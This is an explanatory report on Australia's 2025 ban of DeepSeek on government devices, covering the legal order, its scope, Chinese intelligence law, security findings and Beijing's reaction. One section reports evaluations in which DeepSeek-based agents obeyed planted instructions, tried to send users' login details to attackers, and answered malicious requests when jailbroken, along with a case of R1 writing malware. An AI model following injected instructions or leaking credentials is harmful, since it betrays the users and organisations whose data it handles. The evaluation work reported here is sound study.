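# Australia's February 2025 ban on DeepSeek across federal government devices

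## What the Australian Government ordered, and whom it bound

On the night of 4 February 2025, Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered federal agencies to remove the products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from their systems and devices and keep them off. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, fifteen days earlier. Australia was among the first countries to act against the company (The Japan Times, 2025), and most Australian states and territories had their own bans within about a week. The order was roughly what the press generally called it, a ban on DeepSeek across the federal government, but it did not cover a number of public bodies and probably did not cover one way of using DeepSeek's models.

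### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and is based in Hangzhou. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which is reportedly the company's only funder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The company launched its chatbot app on 10 January 2025, according to *DeepSeek*, Julia Stoyanovich's testimony to the US Congress (2025). On 20 January it released R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out its working before answering. Capital Brief's *Australia's DeepSeek ban 'challenging to enforce' due to open source code* described R1 as a rival to the best American models that was cheaper to run.

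The app went to the top of Apple's US download chart. The reported cost of building the model, US$5.6 million, alarmed investors, and chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell sharply. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American AI companies. In Australia the app was still the most popular free download on the morning after the ban, ahead of ChatGPT.

When people use DeepSeek's app or website, their prompts go to a service run by DeepSeek, which stores the data it collects in China. But anyone can also download R1's weights for free and run the model on their own computers, without sending prompts to DeepSeek. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Engineers call this local deployment, and they call a model released this way "open-weight" or, more loosely, "open source". Other companies can host the model too, and Stoyanovich pointed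 out that developers could already get R1 through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security firm Tenable, said in Cyber Daily's *The Industry Speaks* (2025) that blocking DeepSeek's website and app is straightforward, but blocking the model is harder because people can run it on a laptop or in another provider's cloud.

### The power behind the order

Foster acted under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rules for its own agencies. The rules cover staff, buildings, information and technology, and most of them are standing requirements. Since April 2023 the secretary in charge of the framework has also been able to issue one-off mandatory directions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Policy update* (2023) announced this power and its first use, against TikTok. The power first belonged to the secretary of that department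 and has since moved to the secretary of Home Affairs, who considers advice from the government's technical authorities before issuing a direction. The head of each agency must comply with it.

The DeepSeek order is formally PSPF Direction 001-2025. It is the fifth direction listed in the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, and only the second to name a product. The three directions of July 2024 were more routine. They required agencies to manage the risks of vulnerable technology, to look for foreign ownership or influence in what they buy, and to pass cyber threat information to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

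Tony Burke, the Home Affairs minister, announced the decision, but Foster, a public servant, formally made it. She signed the direction on the advice of national security and intelligence agencies, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, and wrote that she had "determined" that DeepSeek posed an unacceptable level of security risk. Her reason was that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data and that a foreign government could demand it.

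### What agencies had to do

The order required agencies to "identify and remove all existing instances" of DeepSeek products, applications and web services, as quoted in AFP's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on govt devices* (2025). It took effect without a notice period, on Wednesday 5 February according to AFP, or at 10.30 the night before according to SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices*.

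They then had to prevent any further "access, use or installation". "Access" covers the website as well as the app. Queensland's version of the ban gives an idea of what this involves in practice. The Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy (Repealed)* (2025) suggested that agencies use their fleet management software, which controls what staff can install on work phones and laptops, to find and delete the app, and internet filters to block the web service.

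Agencies also had to confirm that they had removed DeepSeek from all relevant devices, as Cyber Daily's *Federal government bans DeepSeek AI from all government devices* (2025) reported.

An agency could request an exemption only if it needed DeepSeek for "national security or regulatory functions, including compliance and law enforcement functions". This could cover an intelligence analyst studying the chatbot or a regulator investigating the company, but not an official who simply finds the tool useful. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* (2025), which follows the federal wording closely, adds that any exemption must have a time limit and include measures to reduce the risk.

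The TikTok direction of April 2023 was much looser. It allowed use of the app for any "legitimate business reason". Burykin's *The Australian government has banned TikTok on public service devices* (2023) lists work objectives, regulatory enforcement, and reaching an audience for marketing or public relations as possible reasons. Each department's own chief security officer decided whether to allow the app, and staff had to use it on a separate device with a generic email address. The direction also applied only to the app. According to a footnote quoted in Cyber Daily's *Australian government TikTok ban is official* (2023), public servants could still open TikTok in a browser, since the Attorney-General's Department regarded the app as the greater risk.

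Katherine Jones, who signed the TikTok direction, warned of extensive data collection and exposure to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions, and Foster used nearly identical words about DeepSeek. Much of the worry about TikTok concerned what the app could gather from a phone, which a browser limits. The terms for DeepSeek were probably stricter partly because users type sensitive material into a chatbot themselves, whether in an app or on a web page.

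### Who had to comply

The direction bound non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. It applied to politicians and their staff as well as public servants, according to Startup Daily's *Chinese gen AI app DeepSeek has been banned from Australian government devices* (2025).

The ban did not bind federal bodies with a separate legal identity. Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices* named two of them, Australia Post and NBN Co, which runs the national broadband network. SBS, a public broadcaster, reported that it and the ABC were also outside the ban. Some of these large organisations hold a lot of personal data. King & Wood Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025) explains that the government expects such corporate bodies to treat the framework as "better practice",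 so they were encouraged but not obliged to follow it. Private contractors must follow the framework's rules where their contracts with the government require it, as many do.

The ban did not cover private phones that had no connection to government networks. It also did not apply to the general public, whom the government urged to be well informed about how companies use their data. The government strongly encouraged operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications companies, to take the same steps as the agencies, but did not order them to, according to *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers* (Packham, 2025).

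### Does the ban cover a downloaded model?

Foster's order applied to "DeepSeek products, applications and web services". Whether an agency may download R1 and run it on its own servers depends on how one defines that phrase.

South Australia and Victoria define the term in the same words, to cover everything that DeepSeek or its related companies supply "directly or indirectly". That is broad enough to include the paid interface programmers use to connect their own software to DeepSeek's models. Both states exempt open-source language models if the entire codebase is available for inspection, the model runs locally on a government system, and the agency has taken appropriate measures to reduce the risk.

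Information Age and InnovationAus both quoted several passages of the federal direction, but neither reproduced its definition. The evidence that the direction contains the same exception is therefore indirect, though fairly good. South Australia's ruling repeats the direction's main sentences almost word for word, and the Victorian Government describes its *Administrative Guideline* as a response to the same direction. The two states use an identical definition with the same exception. They are unlikely to have written it separately, and the federal direction is the obvious common source. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, also read the bans this way. He said in comments published by Scimex (2025) that some had banned the app but that "the model hasn't" been banned.

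The published texts from Western Australia and Queensland contain no such exception, but this is weak evidence that their rules differ from the federal direction. Both texts are short, neither defines DeepSeek products, and both say they align with the federal direction.

Even where the exception clearly applies, it is hard to use. The condition about the codebase suits ordinary software, because an expert can read the code and see what the program does. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. DeepSeek publishes both code and weights, but neither state explains whether this satisfies the condition, or what measures would be appropriate for a model running locally. It is also unclear how the rules apply when an American company hosts R1 in its own cloud. The prompts would not go to DeepSeek, but the model would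 not be running "locally on a government system", and one could argue that DeepSeek had supplied it indirectly. A cautious agency would probably treat this arrangement as forbidden.

### The states and territories

New South Wales acted before the federal order, in late January, but its ban was a different kind of measure. The Department of Customer Service told its staff that it was blocking DeepSeek as a precaution, which it described as its usual approach to "many new and emerging applications". It did not claim to have found a particular threat.

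The others followed the federal government. South Australia's ruling took effect on 5 February and went somewhat further than the federal order as reported. It required agencies to instruct staff not to use DeepSeek for any government work or enter government information into it. Unlike a block on work devices, that instruction also covers what employees do on their own devices. Agencies that let staff read official material on their own phones also had to assess the risk of DeepSeek being on those phones.

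By the time iTnews published *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*, Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory had also issued bans, and the Australian Capital Territory had set one for 10 February. The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) required the state's agencies to report their compliance by 19 February. It did not affect other AI products.

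Tasmania told iTnews that it was still considering its position. Then, on 11 February, the Premier issued a direction under the state's own version of the PSPF, according to *Banning DeepSeek* (Morgan-Wicks, 2025), a message from the head of the state service to all staff.

Victoria's guideline is the most detailed of the state texts and in some ways the softest. It requires public bodies to prevent the installation of DeepSeek products and remove any they find, but only encourages them to block use of the service with technical controls. A body can depart from the guideline if its head gives written reasons to the Department of Premier and Cabinet. Exemptions are for law enforcement and regulatory work. Exempt users must work on a standalone device with no access to official information, use a generic email address, and enter only publicly available information.

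In April 2025 Queensland replaced its separate policies on TikTok and DeepSeek with the *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025), which has a single list of forbidden products. The policy allows "legitimate business use" of anything on the list, after a risk assessment and with the approval of the agency's accountable officer. These uses need not relate to security or regulation, so on paper a Queensland agency can get an exemption for DeepSeek more easily than a federal agency can.

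### From single orders to a deny list

On 21 February 2025, seventeen days after the DeepSeek direction, Foster issued another against the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab. It required agencies to remove Kaspersky's products and prevent their installation. Foster also wrote in it of the need for "a strong policy signal to critical infrastructure". On 25 February, in *Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee opening statement*, Foster (2025) presented the two directions together as measures to manage security risks to government systems. The United States had banned Kaspersky's software from government departments in 2017, as Startup Daily pointed out, but Australia had not done so at the time.

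After issuing three separate directions against three companies, the federal government moved to a standing list in October 2025, as Queensland had done in April. Foster signed PSPF Direction 004-2025 on 22 October. It requires agencies to follow a new Commonwealth Technology Standard, which contains a deny list, and gave them until 31 October to remove everything on that list. According to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025), agencies must also remove or block anything Home Affairs adds later, so the department no longer needs a new direction for each product. Exemptions remain for legitimate business reasons, such as regulatory, national security and law enforcement work. The direction also set up a system for agencies to share their risk assessments of suppliers, with the supporting policies and processes due by 2 February 2026.

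The public part of the list had three entries: TikTok, Kaspersky and DeepSeek. iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* described the third as an "AI product built on DeepSeek's open-source large language model". Read literally, this is a considerable change because it would cover products that other companies build on R1. It is also hard to reconcile with the exception for locally run models in the South Australian and Victorian texts. But the description also fits DeepSeek's own chatbot, which the company built on its open model, and the reporter may have meant only that. The wording of the Commonwealth Technology Standard would settle the question, but the Australian Government's public list of PSPF standards did not include it in early 2026, even though the list named others whose text only government staff can open.

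## The government's case: sensitive data within reach of Chinese law

Foster gave the government's reasoning in one sentence of the direction. Agencies had to manage the risks of DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data", and of that data's exposure to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law", as InnovationAus quoted it. "Extrajudicial" means without going through a court. Foster did not name China in the sentence, but DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, and no other government has that kind of power to direct it.

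Foster's argument rests on what could happen, and she did not say that China had obtained anything from DeepSeek. If officials paste government documents into the chatbot, DeepSeek has copies. If Chinese authorities then ask for those copies, Australian law cannot stop the company from handing them over, and the Australian government might not find out. An agency that waited for proof of a leak would act too late to prevent it. Acting early also caused little disruption, because the app was less than a month old and few agencies could have come to depend on it.

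Foster wrote that she had considered "threat and risks analysis", but the government did not publish the advice behind it. The Department of Home Affairs explains on its website what the direction requires, but does not describe the threat. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the intelligence agencies knew something specific about DeepSeek or reasoned only from public facts.

Burke said the decision rested on security assessments, not on the chatbot's Chinese origin, according to Firstpost's *Australia bans DeepSeek on govt devices over national security concerns*. He also called the ban "country agnostic". Justin Bassi, head of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, questioned that description in comments to Packham. He said China's laws compel companies to share data with the country's intelligence services, which gives a reason to worry about Chinese applications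 in particular. Bassi seems to be right about the logic of the order. Many apps collect a lot of data, but in Foster's sentence DeepSeek differs because the Chinese government can ask for that data. The United States gave a similar reason in October 2026, citing the risk of sensitive federal data reaching China, as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported.

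### What Chinese law allows

Critics of Chinese technology cite the National Intelligence Law of June 2017 more often than any other law. Article 7 obliges any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law", in a rough English translation of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017). They must also keep the secrets of that work. Intelligence agencies may require any relevant organisation or citizen to provide necessary help, according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020). Article 16 deals with officers' power to read or collect files, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*.

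"Intelligence work" has a very wide meaning in the law. Murray Scot Tanner, writing for Lawfare in 2017, pointed out that it covers open and secret information, collected at home or abroad, in defence of almost any national interest, including economic prosperity. A draft Australian position on iron ore or a shortlist for a defence tender would qualify. Tanner's article, reposted by WITA as *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, also notes that the authorities can detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work. The law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failure to help, so a manager who refused a request would be taking a serious personal risk.

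The phrase "in accordance with the law" probably limits Article 7 little, because the same law defines the permitted purposes so broadly and nothing in the article requires a judge's approval. The text alone doesn't show how often officials use the law, or whether they have ever used it on DeepSeek.

The location of the servers matters separately from the nationality of the company. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in a bulletin (NCSC, 2023) that newer Chinese laws had expanded the government's legal grounds for accessing data that American firms hold in China. If a Chinese company keeps its users' data in another country, Beijing can still put pressure on the company, but local laws and staff may get in the way. DeepSeek is exposed on both counts because the company and its servers are in China.

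### One draft and three ways to process it

An official in Canberra who asks R1 to shorten a confidential draft faces three risks. Someone outside the department could get hold of the text, which is data exposure. The app or website could be badly built, allowing criminals or spies to break in. The model itself could behave badly, for example by slanting its answer. How much each risk matters depends on where the official runs the model.

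If an official pastes a draft into DeepSeek's app, the app sends the text to DeepSeek's servers in China, together with details about the phone. The company can store the text, use it for training and pass it to its own suppliers, and the Chinese authorities can demand it. Deleting the app afterwards does not retrieve the text. The official is also exposed to any flaws in the app or in DeepSeek's databases, and to the way the model tends to behave.

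If the official uses R1 through another company's cloud, such as Microsoft's, the draft goes to that company, and DeepSeek receives nothing unless the host passes it on. The draft has still left the department, so its safety depends on the host's security, its contract and the laws of the countries where it operates. But Chinese authorities have little practical power over an American company's data centre in Sydney. The flaws in DeepSeek's app no longer matter either. The model behaves much the same unless the host has modified it.

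If a department runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines, a draft entered into it need not leave them. The model's weights cannot send data by themselves. Christakis explained in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that local deployment removes the flow of data to China, the exposure to Chinese security laws and the reliance on DeepSeek's security.

The software distributed with the weights needs more care. The security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but found modified versions that could run arbitrary code when loaded. By early 2026, searching the site for R1 returned more than 1,000 derivative models. Another firm, HiddenLayer, noted that even the official configuration prompts the user to switch on a setting that lets the download run its own Python code. A careful agency would use the official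 files, inspect that code and keep the machine off the internet.

Foster's reasoning therefore applies fully to the app and website but hardly at all to a well-run local deployment, which helps explain why the South Australian and Victorian governments exempt such deployments.

### What was public by 4 February 2025

The Australian security company CyberCX published an advisory a few days before the order. The page is dated 31 January 2024, but the year must be an error for 2025, since the page describes the app's launch in January 2025. CyberCX (2025) judged it "almost certain" that the Chinese government could direct and control DeepSeek, its models and its users' data. It recommended that organisations, especially government departments and operators of critical infrastructure, strongly consider restricting the app, at least temporarily.

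CyberCX based this judgement on the intelligence law, on growing cooperation between Chinese companies and the intelligence services, and on DeepSeek's own terms. It contrasted DeepSeek, whose terms put its services under the law of mainland China, with TikTok, which says that it follows local laws and stores data outside China. Those terms are good evidence that the Chinese state could control the data, but CyberCX did not report any instance of the state doing so. CyberCX also recommended that organisations ban staff from entering sensitive information into any AI application that sends data outside a controlled environment, which would also rule out the official in the example pasting the draft into ChatGPT.

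DeepSeek's privacy policy was the most straightforward piece of evidence. According to CyberCX, the company reserved the right to collect device details and keystroke patterns, to share information to meet "legal obligations" or perform tasks in the public interest, and to keep it for "as long as necessary". It stored everything in China. Christakis wrote that the version of 5 December 2024 did not mention where the data would be stored. But CyberCX read the policy at the time, and Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, wrote that within days of the app's success the policy "candidly disclosed" storage in China. The policy therefore very likely included the disclosure before the ban. The December 2025 version still states that the company directly collects, processes and stores personal data in China.

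On 29 January the cloud-security company Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password (Fortune, 2025). Its researchers found it within minutes while examining about 30 of DeepSeek's internet-facing addresses. The database held more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January, with users' chats and secret access keys in plain text. An intruder could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

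Wiz's researchers only listed what was there and did not report whether anyone else had got in first. They had found carelessness by a company that had grown very quickly, which had nothing to do with Article 7. The finding still strengthened the case for the ban, because any foreign spy could have read those chats without asking DeepSeek for them.

Public sources were enough to support Foster's statement. DeepSeek had disclosed what data it collected and where it stored that data, and anyone could read the Chinese law.

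### What a test of the app found

On 6 February, two days after the order, the mobile-security company NowSecure (2025) published the results of running DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and inspecting its traffic. The developers had switched off an Apple protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data unencrypted, and the app sent some registration and device data unencrypted, including the phone's language and operating system. Anyone controlling a network along the route could read or alter that data. NowSecure mentioned Salt Typhoon, a China-based hacking group that had broken into American internet providers in late 2024, as an attacker that could do this.

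The testers also traced one of the app's encryption functions as it ran. It used an outdated cipher with a key written into the app, so anyone who took the app apart could find the key. In the case they traced, the function was encrypting a user ID. The testers recovered sensitive data, including a username and password, from a cache on the phone, though an attacker would normally need the unlocked phone to do the same.

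NowSecure warned in its summary that prompts were also at risk, but the evidence for this is weaker. The unencrypted requests it reproduced contained information about the device, and the chat addresses on its list all use HTTPS, the standard encrypted connection. An eavesdropper would probably have learned what phone an official was using, but would not have been able to read the official's prompts.

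Device data can help identify people worth spying on, even when their questions are innocent. NowSecure gave the example of two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student, while the other is a much more interesting target because they are using a new iPad connected to FirstNet, the American network for emergency services. The company acknowledged that many apps collect this sort of information.

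Some of the data went to Volcengine, a cloud platform built by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that NowSecure could not tell whether ByteDance was only renting DeepSeek its cloud service or whether the two companies shared data more widely. The address of one Volcengine server traced back to an American telecommunications company, but this does not establish where the data ended up. The test showed poor engineering and a transfer of device data to a supplier. NowSecure sells app testing, so it had an interest in alarming results, but it published enough technical detail for others to check. It also advised organisations that wanted to use the model to host it themselves or use a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft.

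### Where South Korean users' prompts went

The best evidence about the prompts themselves comes from South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there from 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025 while the regulator investigated. People could still use the website, or the app if they already had it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

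On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) reported that four to five companies received the data, which included prompts and device, network and app information. DeepSeek had sent the full prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance affiliate that provides the Volcengine cloud. This finding is stronger than an inference from network traffic because the commission had DeepSeek's documents on overseas transfers.

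DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and said it needed the transfers to improve security and the user interface. The commission answered that neither purpose required sending entire prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that the commission recommended DeepSeek immediately delete what it had already sent. By 28 April new users could download the app again, but an official told The Asia Business Daily that the commission had not yet verified the deletion.

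In the case of the official with the draft, a second Chinese company could have received the whole text. The finding concerned Korean users, and nobody has published an equivalent investigation for Australia, but DeepSeek is unlikely to have set up this arrangement for South Korea alone. The finding does not show that Volcano Engine gave anything to the Chinese state. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that services such as ChatGPT also send data abroad, but he objected that DeepSeek had done so without telling its users or asking their permission.

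The investigation also weakened one of the more alarming claims about the app, that it collected users' keystroke patterns. DeepSeek told the commission that it had never done so in any country and had put the clause in its privacy policy prematurely, while still designing the service. This is the company's own account, but a privacy policy can cover more than a company actually does. DeepSeek then removed the clause, added a way to opt out of having prompts used for training, and began checking users' ages. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

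DeepSeek changed its consent forms and stopped a data transfer when the Korean regulator insisted, but it kept its servers in China. No privacy regulator can exempt a Chinese company from Chinese intelligence law, so Foster's concern would have remained even if DeepSeek had fully complied with the Korean recommendations.

### The claim that Beijing already has the data

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official went further, alleging anonymously to Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with "Beijing's surveillance apparatus" (Taipei Times, 2025). The official also said that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that it appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the Chinese military and its suppliers.

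If the first allegation is true, Foster's hypothetical risk is an actual one. But the official published no evidence for it, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its privacy practices. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement records. Even if they are genuine, they show only that the military bought or used DeepSeek's technology, not that it received anyone's chats. American lawmakers had earlier made a narrower claim, that DeepSeek sends American users' data through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. That would bring the data closer to the state, but it would not show that an intelligence agency read it.

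The public evidence shows that China has the legal power to demand the data and that whole prompts went to a ByteDance affiliate, but not that the Chinese state has obtained them. The lack of evidence that it has should reassure an agency only slightly, because Article 7 requires those who help the intelligence services to keep quiet about it, so a successful demand would probably leave no public trace. The same secrecy makes the suspicion almost impossible for DeepSeek to disprove, and is a good reason to describe state access as a risk rather than a fact.

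### How the model behaves wherever it runs

Foster did not mention the model's behaviour in that sentence, but others raised it from the start. CyberCX asked the app about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and got a refusal, but got ten paragraphs when it asked about the 2021 US Capitol riot. CyberCX also got a response that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times". The same month, the security firm Kela got R1 to write malware using a trick that OpenAI had blocked in ChatGPT years earlier.

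The largest official test came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own systems, as Christakis explained, so the results apply to the models, not the app or DeepSeek's servers.

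CAISI tested the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions in the material they were given. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. The R1-0528 agents tried to send users' login details to an attacker 37% of the time, compared with an average of 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI also tried "jailbreaking", wording a harmful request to get around a model's safety training. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

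CAISI is not neutral. It was acting on instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But private tests had similar results. WithSecure, a Finnish security company, ranked R1 17th of 19 models for resistance to planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 77% of the time on R1 and 27% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview.

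Most of this matters little to an official who only wants a draft shortened. The official is not trying to jailbreak the model, and a text about road funding gives it few chances to promote Beijing's views, though a brief on Taiwan would give it more. The danger is greatest when an agency connects the model to its email or files. Hidden instructions in a hostile message could then hijack the model and make it send documents to whoever wrote the message, Chinese or not, even if the agency had installed the model locally to keep those documents in. Local deployment solves the problem Foster described, but an agency would still need to restrict what the model can access.

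The numbers are also getting old. CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only capability and cost, not hijacking, jailbreaking or political slant. An agency wanting to know whether V4 Pro is safer than R1 would have to look elsewhere or run its own tests.

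## The case against: China's protest and Australian doubts

China's foreign ministry replied to the ban on 5 February 2025, the day after Foster signed the order. Andrew Charlton, the Australian government's cyber security envoy, had told the ABC that information uploaded to DeepSeek might not stay private and that such apps could expose users to malware. According to eNCA's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on government devices*, the ministry rejected this, saying the Chinese government would "never require enterprises or individuals to illegally collect or store data", and objected to the "politicisation of economic, trade and technological issues".

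On 6 February, a reporter from South Korea's Yonhap agency asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about restrictions on DeepSeek in six countries, including Australia. Guo gave one answer for all six, recorded in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025* (2025). He repeated the denial about illegal data collection and said that China opposed moves to "overstretch the concept of national security". He added that China would protect its companies' lawful rights, but he announced no countermeasure.

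Xiao Qian, then China's ambassador in Canberra, gave a fuller reply in an opinion article in The Australian on 3 March. Chambers (2025), in *Beijing envoy's AI 'overstretch'*, quoted him as warning that restrictions on DeepSeek would slow technological progress worldwide and harm the global economy. He also defended the company, writing that its privacy policies met the strictest international standards, that it was open about where it stored data, and that it used advanced encryption. Much of the article, though, invited Australia to work with China on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese ambassador calls for China, Australia AI cooperation* (2025).

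The most quoted phrase of the dispute, that the ban was "ideological discrimination", came from Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, not from the Chinese government. Liu said it in Global Times' *Australia’s ban on DeepSeek reflects ideological bias* (2025). Information Age credited the phrase to "China" in its opening sentence and to Liu further down, while Radio Free Asia's *China calls Australia’s DeepSeek ban ‘politicization of technological issues’* correctly attributed it to an expert. The Global Times is a state-run tabloid, so Liu's view was welcome enough in Beijing. Guo came close to it on 10 February, when he answered a question about DeepSeek by saying that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference", as CGTN's *China stands ready to enhance exchange and cooperation on AI* (2025) reported. But the ministry's statement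 on Australia was milder and more routine.

### What the denial leaves out

The ministry's denial depends on the word "illegally". Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law probably lets Chinese intelligence officers demand an Australian official's draft from DeepSeek. Such a demand would not break the ministry's promise, which in any case covers collecting and storing data, not handing it over. The denial could be sincere without addressing Foster's concern, which was about directions that conflict with Australian law, whatever their status in China.

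China would have answered Australia's concern more directly by committing not to demand foreign users' data from DeepSeek, though Australian officials would have had trouble verifying that commitment.

Xiao's defence of DeepSeek's privacy practices was weak even when he wrote it, because DeepSeek's open database, the poor encryption in its app and the South Korean investigation were already public. He was right that the company disclosed where it kept its data, but it kept the data in China, which was the basis of the Australian concern.

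### Did Australia overstretch "national security"?

This complaint is stronger, because almost any foreign service that holds data could pose some risk, so a government that doesn't have to show its evidence can exclude a competitor whenever it likes. Warwick Powell, an adjunct professor at Queensland University of Technology and former adviser to Kevin Rudd, made a version of this argument in Global Times' *For Australia, China is ready to be a partner* (2025). He said Australia had never presented substantive evidence for its ban on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and was soft on American technology even though US intelligence and law enforcement agencies can access Australians' data. The government did not publish the advice behind the DeepSeek order either, so outsiders cannot rule out a political motive.

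The order was narrow, however, and businesses, universities and the public could still use DeepSeek. Xiao warned against "small yards with high fences", a play on an American slogan for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies, but keeping a free app off government phones and computers seems unlikely to hold back the world economy. Yu Lei of Shandong University told the Global Times that Australia wants China to buy its iron ore, wine and lobster while denying DeepSeek equal access to the Australian market. But the order restricted only what software government staff could use and left the rest of the market open.

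Liu argued that if Australia's concern were really technological, it would also have blocked OpenAI and other American companies that had "integrated with DeepSeek". He gave no example of what OpenAI had integrated, but Microsoft did offer R1 in its cloud. His argument fails because Microsoft's copy does not send prompts to DeepSeek. *China slams politicization of tech as nations restrict DeepSeek* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, made a similar point in DeepSeek's defence, noting that the models cannot pass private data to third parties when people run them locally. That is a good argument for exempting local deployment, as South Australia and Victoria do, but it doesn't apply to the app, which most people were using.

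### No sign of retaliation against Australia

China does not appear to have punished Australia for the ban. News reports describe protests but no reprisal. Korporaal (2026), looking back on Xiao's four and a half years in Canberra, discussed disputes over trade, Taiwan and the Port of Darwin but none over DeepSeek. A quiet measure, such as slower customs checks, would be harder to spot. Chinese warships were sailing towards Perth when Xiao's article came out, but Chambers, who reported both, did not link the ships to the ban.

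Beijing had reacted more harshly a few years earlier, when the Morrison government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid. China put tariffs on Australian wine and barley and obstructed imports of beef, lobster and coal. It lifted the last of those barriers, on live rock lobsters, only in late 2024, and probably saw little point in restarting a trade dispute over an app on government phones. In July 2025 Xiao wrote in The Australian Financial Review that relations faced "favorable opportunities", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to Australia Xiao Qian Publishes an Article* (2025).

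Rintoul reported in *Beijing’s envoy says Australia’s resistance to AI collaboration ‘great pity’* that China tried and failed during 2025 to extend its free trade agreement with Australia to AI and digital technology. In January 2026 Ambassador Xiao called Australia's caution a "great pity" and said the door to cooperation was completely closed. He proposed joint research ventures and commercial AI products, at a pace comfortable for Australia. He named technology and defence as the two points of friction during his time in the post.

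Xiao's phrase "completely closed" was an exaggeration, at least for universities. In comments published by Scimex the day after the ban, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney said her study of publications had found that China was Australia's largest partner in AI research. Xiao's complaint is fairer if he meant the Australian government, which had shown no interest in a joint AI programme.

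### A harsher reply to Washington

When the United States made public its own order against DeepSeek in October 2026, China's foreign ministry used nearly the same wording as before. According to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning again opposed "overstretching" national security and politicising technology and trade, and promised to safeguard Chinese companies' rights.

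The commerce ministry went much further the same day. Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) reported that the ministry called the order discriminatory, told the United States to revoke it, and threatened "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests. Australia had received no such ultimatum. One reason may be that the American order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, so it threatens more of the Chinese AI business. The order also came amid disputes over advanced chips and American accusations that Chinese companies had copied the abilities of US models. Chinese officials had treated Washington as the main opponent from the start. In early 2025 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, listed Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek and asked how many more bans the United States wanted.

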